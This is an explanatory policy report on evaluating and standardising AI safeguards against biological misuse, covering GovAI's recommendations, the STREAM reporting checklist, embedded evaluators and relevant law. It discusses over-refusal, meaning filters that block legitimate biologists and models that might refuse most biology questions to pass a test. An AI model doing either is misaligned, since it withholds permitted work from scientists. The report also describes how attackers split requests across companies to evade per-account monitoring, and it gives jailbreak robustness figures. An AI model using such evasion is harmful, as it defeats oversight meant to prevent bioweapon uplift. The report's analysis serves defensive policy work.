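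An attacker can also divide a project among several models. The earlier monitoring rule, which counts an account's suspicious requests, would catch about 95% of attackers who sent all 50 requests to one company. If an attacker split the requests evenly among three companies, the chance that at least one would flag them would fall to about 27%. A single company can sometimes link several accounts to one person, but separate companies would have to share information about their users to do so.

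Dangerous groups already use models from more than one company. The Irish Times mentions University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases for help with explosives. That case didn't involve biology, and the militants may simply have used whichever models were available rather than dividing the work among models to avoid detection.

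### What developers agree on so far

The leading developers largely agree on when a model becomes dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum compared their published safety policies and found that they use slightly different versions of the same biological threshold, which a model crosses when it gives significant uplift to people with limited scientific expertise.

They have not agreed on what a developer must do once a model crosses that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum makes no claim about which combination of guardrails is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure the guardrails' resilience.

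Without a common method, the figures that developers publish are hard to compare. Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.4% on BioTIER, but one set of prompts may be much easier than the other. NTI (2026) explains in an outline for a working group that a result describes a particular system tested under a particular procedure. Changing the tools, the active guardrails, the scoring or the testers' effort can change the result, even if the underlying model stays the same.

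### GovAI's seven recommendations

In June 2026, the research institute GovAI published the most direct attempt at a common method. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations under four principles. It represents its authors' views and has not been formally peer reviewed.

The first principle is that guardrail results should be comparable across companies. Developers would test their guardrails on shared benchmarks and publish the results for each category of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts (recommendation 1). They would also report robustness in a standard form, including how easily people can bypass the guardrails and how well the model performs once they are bypassed (2). Readers could then use the breakdown to find subjects that the guardrails barely cover, and the false-positive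 rate to identify a developer whose model refuses everything.

Next, developers would report separately on each major deployment configuration (3). A single score for a model would not show differences between deployments. In August 2026, for example, some cloud platforms still sold Claude Fable with the old biology filter, while others did not.

The third principle is that safeguards should be dynamic. Developers would specify how their requirements get stricter as a model gives more uplift within one capability tier (4). Tiers can be very broad. For example, OpenAI labeled ChatGPT agent "High" in July 2025 and gave the much more advanced GPT-6.2 Astra the same label 16 months later. Developers would also report how they reassess and update their guardrails when somebody finds a new weakness (5).

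The last two recommendations are meant to preserve legitimate science. As models become more useful to scientists, developers would set up trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers (6). If those programmes relax the model's restrictions, developers would add other oversight to compensate (7).

To see what this would achieve, imagine a company that sells one model through its own app and through a cloud provider, and gives vetted laboratories a less restricted version. With invented figures, its report might include the following:

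| Recommendation | What the company would report | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared benchmarks | The app refuses 97% of dangerous prompts and 5% of harmless ones | How often it blocks working biologists, whose questions look more like the dangerous prompts |
| 2. Robustness | Experts needed 12 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the model kept 80% of its ability | How long another team, or better software, would need |
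| 3. Each deployment | The cloud version refuses only 85% of dangerous prompts, because its filter is older | Whether customers' own changes weaken it further |
| 4. Rising requirements | A successor that scores above 70% on a virology test must withstand 24 hours of expert attack | Whether that score reflects real help to an attacker |
| 5. Reassessment | Staff repeat the tests every month and have repaired two bypasses, in three and nine days | How many bypasses nobody has reported |
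| 6. Trusted access | The company has admitted 140 laboratories | Whether it admitted the right ones |
| 7. Compensating oversight | Staff review the laboratories' use every week | How much misuse they overlook |

Such a report would be a big improvement on a single refusal rate. A customer could see that the cloud version needs a new filter, and a regulator could compare the 12 hours with a rival's figure. But the report would not establish that the guardrails are good enough. The most information is missing on vetting and monitoring, and the GovAI paper acknowledges that today's evaluations focus on the model and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release.

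They outline a preliminary framework to cover those parts, and sketch how the results could be combined into "safeguard levels". Each level would indicate whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. For example, the invented company's safeguards might be adequate against a novice working alone, but not against a funded team that can spare 12 hours of an expert's time.

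A deployment's score would depend heavily on how evaluators combined the results from its different access routes. In a hypothetical example, a model's app misses 3% of dangerous prompts and its cloud version misses 15%, for an average of 9%. The relevant figure is 15%, because an attacker can choose the cloud version. Within a single route, however, an attacker has to get past every layer of safeguards. A sensible composite score would therefore give credit for extra layers within a route but rate the whole deployment by its weakest route.

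### Reporting what the model can do

A guardrail's score also has to be read alongside what the model could do without it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, which they developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Their checklist has six parts:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, and an example question.
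- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, who or what grades them, and how reliable the grading is.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, which guardrails were active, and what testers did to get its best performance.
- **Model performance:** typical scores, the uncertainty around them, and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or another comparison if a human one would not be suitable.
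- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

Developers have often left such details out. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that claim a model is "above human average" without defining which humans, and others that give results only with the guardrails on, so readers can't tell how dangerous the model would be after a jailbreak. OpenAI tested o3 on a published multiple-choice test that it had rewritten as open-ended questions. This made the test more realistic, but outsiders can't follow such changes unless the developer documents them well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports, for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each gave useful details that the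 others lacked, so all three companies could have improved their reports by including the kinds of details the others gave.

STREAM also has a procedure for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. Readers still can't check those details themselves, but they can rely on the third party instead of the developer.

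The standard covers only how well a test is reported. A developer could complete the whole checklist for a test that no longer distinguishes one model from another, and Epoch AI found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all rapidly saturated. Private tests can stay difficult for longer but are harder to compare. In one of OpenAI's in-house tests, described by Turner, a model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished biology experiments will support. The model cannot have read the answers, but other developers cannot run the test.

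Even a complete report goes out of date. SecureBio now regularly repeats BioTIER on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores were stable between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A biologist relying on the earlier figure might have avoided a model that had since become much more useful.

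### Where developers share information

Companies coordinate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its briefs on biology give members a common vocabulary for thresholds, tests and guardrails. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum can persuade members to adopt a practice, but its briefs are not binding.

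Companies can also warn one another directly. When Anthropic shut down the platform that gave scientists hidden access to Claude, it notified the other affected developers. It later published the case, which CBS News covered in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A private warning is more useful for stopping an attack in progress because it can include account details and the exact wording of a jailbreak. A published case has to omit those details, but it can reach developers that don't belong to any group.

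Government institutes can examine several companies' systems, which no developer can do. OpenAI names the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as partners in its biology work. The UK institute has reported that its experts needed much longer to jailbreak some developers' systems than others, but it did not name the developers. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also shields the company with the weakest safeguards from public criticism.

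In October 2026, the UK government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in credits for using their models. The government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists the lab's first tasks as detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Testing guardrails remains the AI Security Institute's job, and the government gave the institute slightly more new money than the lab in the same announcement, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*.

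The most promising channel for developers outside the Forum may be a working group that NTI set up with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. NTI says the group's members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group is working on how to test biological capabilities, which is less sensitive than how to defeat a particular company's guardrails.

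### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. These "embedded" evaluators can see internal records as well as the finished model, so they could in principle check what a company's report leaves out.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without Anthropic's prior approval, with limited redactions for material such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The consulting firm Accenture is also an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group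 with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced a programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme covers four organisations, on narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes time-limited engagements, including a six-person team from Apollo Research for four months and a six-week study by Transluce. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks the work is valuable but the access falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

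Very little of this concerns biology. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* deals with models that escape human control. OpenAI's four assessors are looking at the model's behaviour, its internal workings, and how the company tests and monitors it. Outside groups test OpenAI's models on biology before release instead, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also mentions an outside assessment of whether GPT-5 could plan laboratory work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio as an evaluator, but the employee-like access Anthropic announced is for METR.

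| Channel | Does it cover biological guardrails? |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, through voluntary guidance and information sharing |
| UK and US government institutes | Yes, though they publish few results for named companies |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Mostly no; it starts with detecting and treating disease |
| NTI and Concordia AI working group | Indirectly, through tests of what models can do |
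| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Possibly, through SecureBio; METR's work is on loss of control |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | No biology specialist in the first phase |

The gap matters because Anthropic's judgement of biological risk now rests on evidence outsiders cannot see. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of the private information behind its decision on the model's chemical and biological risk. The reviewers wanted a third party to verify the key claims, partly because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own assessment.

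### What stands in the way

The first obstacle is that a standard needs test questions and examples of bypasses, and publishing them would help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure to balance openness against this risk. But secrecy can hide weak tests, and Epoch AI doubts that concern about dangerous information fully explains how little developers publish about their biology evaluations. A neutral institute could hold a shared set of questions and run them on every company's model, which would let outsiders compare scores without seeing the questions.

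AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry commercial secrets to a rival. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator that knows the field well is likely to work with several companies. During a trial at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research used devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

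Competition law makes some agreements risky because it generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or jointly restrict what they sell. A regulator might object if the largest developers agreed to block a category of biology questions, or to delay releasing models until all of them had a filter, even if their reason was safety. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is much easier to defend, as is a public standard that an outside body writes and any company can adopt. Governments could help by stating in advance which safety agreements they would allow.

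A standard also affects which companies win customers. A company with a very accurate filter has an advantage over rivals whose filters annoy biologists more, so it may not want to share its methods. It may also favour a standard that it already meets and a smaller rival could not afford. Publishing honest figures can also hurt a company. If one company reports that experts broke its guardrails in 12 hours and another reports nothing, the first may look worse even if it is safer.

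Finally, the companies whose participation matters most may be the least likely to join. In the two-firm example, a third firm without a filter would return the expected harm to $200 million a year. Developers of open-weight models cannot meet some of the requirements because they cannot monitor copies that other people run. Governments have not necessarily filled this gap. Forkast reports that the White House's August 2026 AI framework excludes open-weight models from its voluntary pre-release review.

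### What the law requires

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk to assess. The duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, and to open-weight models in this category. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

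California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, and to follow what they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These are mainly events such as actual injury or loss of control, so a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

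Neither the EU nor the two states set a minimum refusal rate, a minimum time that safeguards must withstand expert attackers, or a list of biology topics to block. The EU can judge whether a developer has reduced its risks enough. The American laws mostly hold developers to their own published plans, so a company could comply with them by following a weak plan.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way of meeting that pledge, so a company can claim to have kept its promise without an auditor who specialises in biology.

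The American rules may also change. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) called for a federal requirement to test models, publish a system card with each release and issue a risk report at least every six months. It argued that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law. A draft bill from Anthropic that had leaked by late October would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was clearly better than passing no law.

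### Whether to require a minimum now

The two-firm example shows why a legal minimum would help. If every developer has to have a filter, none loses customers to a rival for having one, and none has to trust a rival's promise. Fines would also make it more expensive to go without a filter. Voluntary action depends too much on which company happens to be ahead, as SecureBio argues using the example of Claude Mythos. Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies and government agencies so that they could strengthen their cyber defences, and this worked only because Anthropic chose to act responsibly.

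*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a modest minimum standard, under which developers would use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a fixed set of readily accessible jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several frontier models do not meet this standard. Because these jailbreaks are easy to find, a company can't easily argue that it needs more research before addressing them.

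The argument against setting a standard now is that nobody can yet measure guardrails well enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings where researchers got them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as systems become more complex.

If the law set a numerical threshold, small measurement errors could determine whether a model complied. If a model had to refuse 95% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 would have failed in May with 94.9% and passed in July with 95.0%, though its guardrails had hardly changed. A developer could also pass by training its model on similar questions or by making it refuse most biology questions. After passing, the developer would have little legal reason to improve the guardrails, and legislators might take years to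 replace a test that was no longer useful.

These objections are strong against requiring a fixed score but much weaker against requiring developers to report results in a common format, let independent testers check them, and fix publicly known jailbreaks within a set time. Governments could impose those requirements now and have a technical agency choose and update the tests. The agency would also need to repeat the tests regularly, because a model's refusal rate can change after release. Governments could wait to require a specific safeguard level until different testers reliably give the same deployment the same rating.
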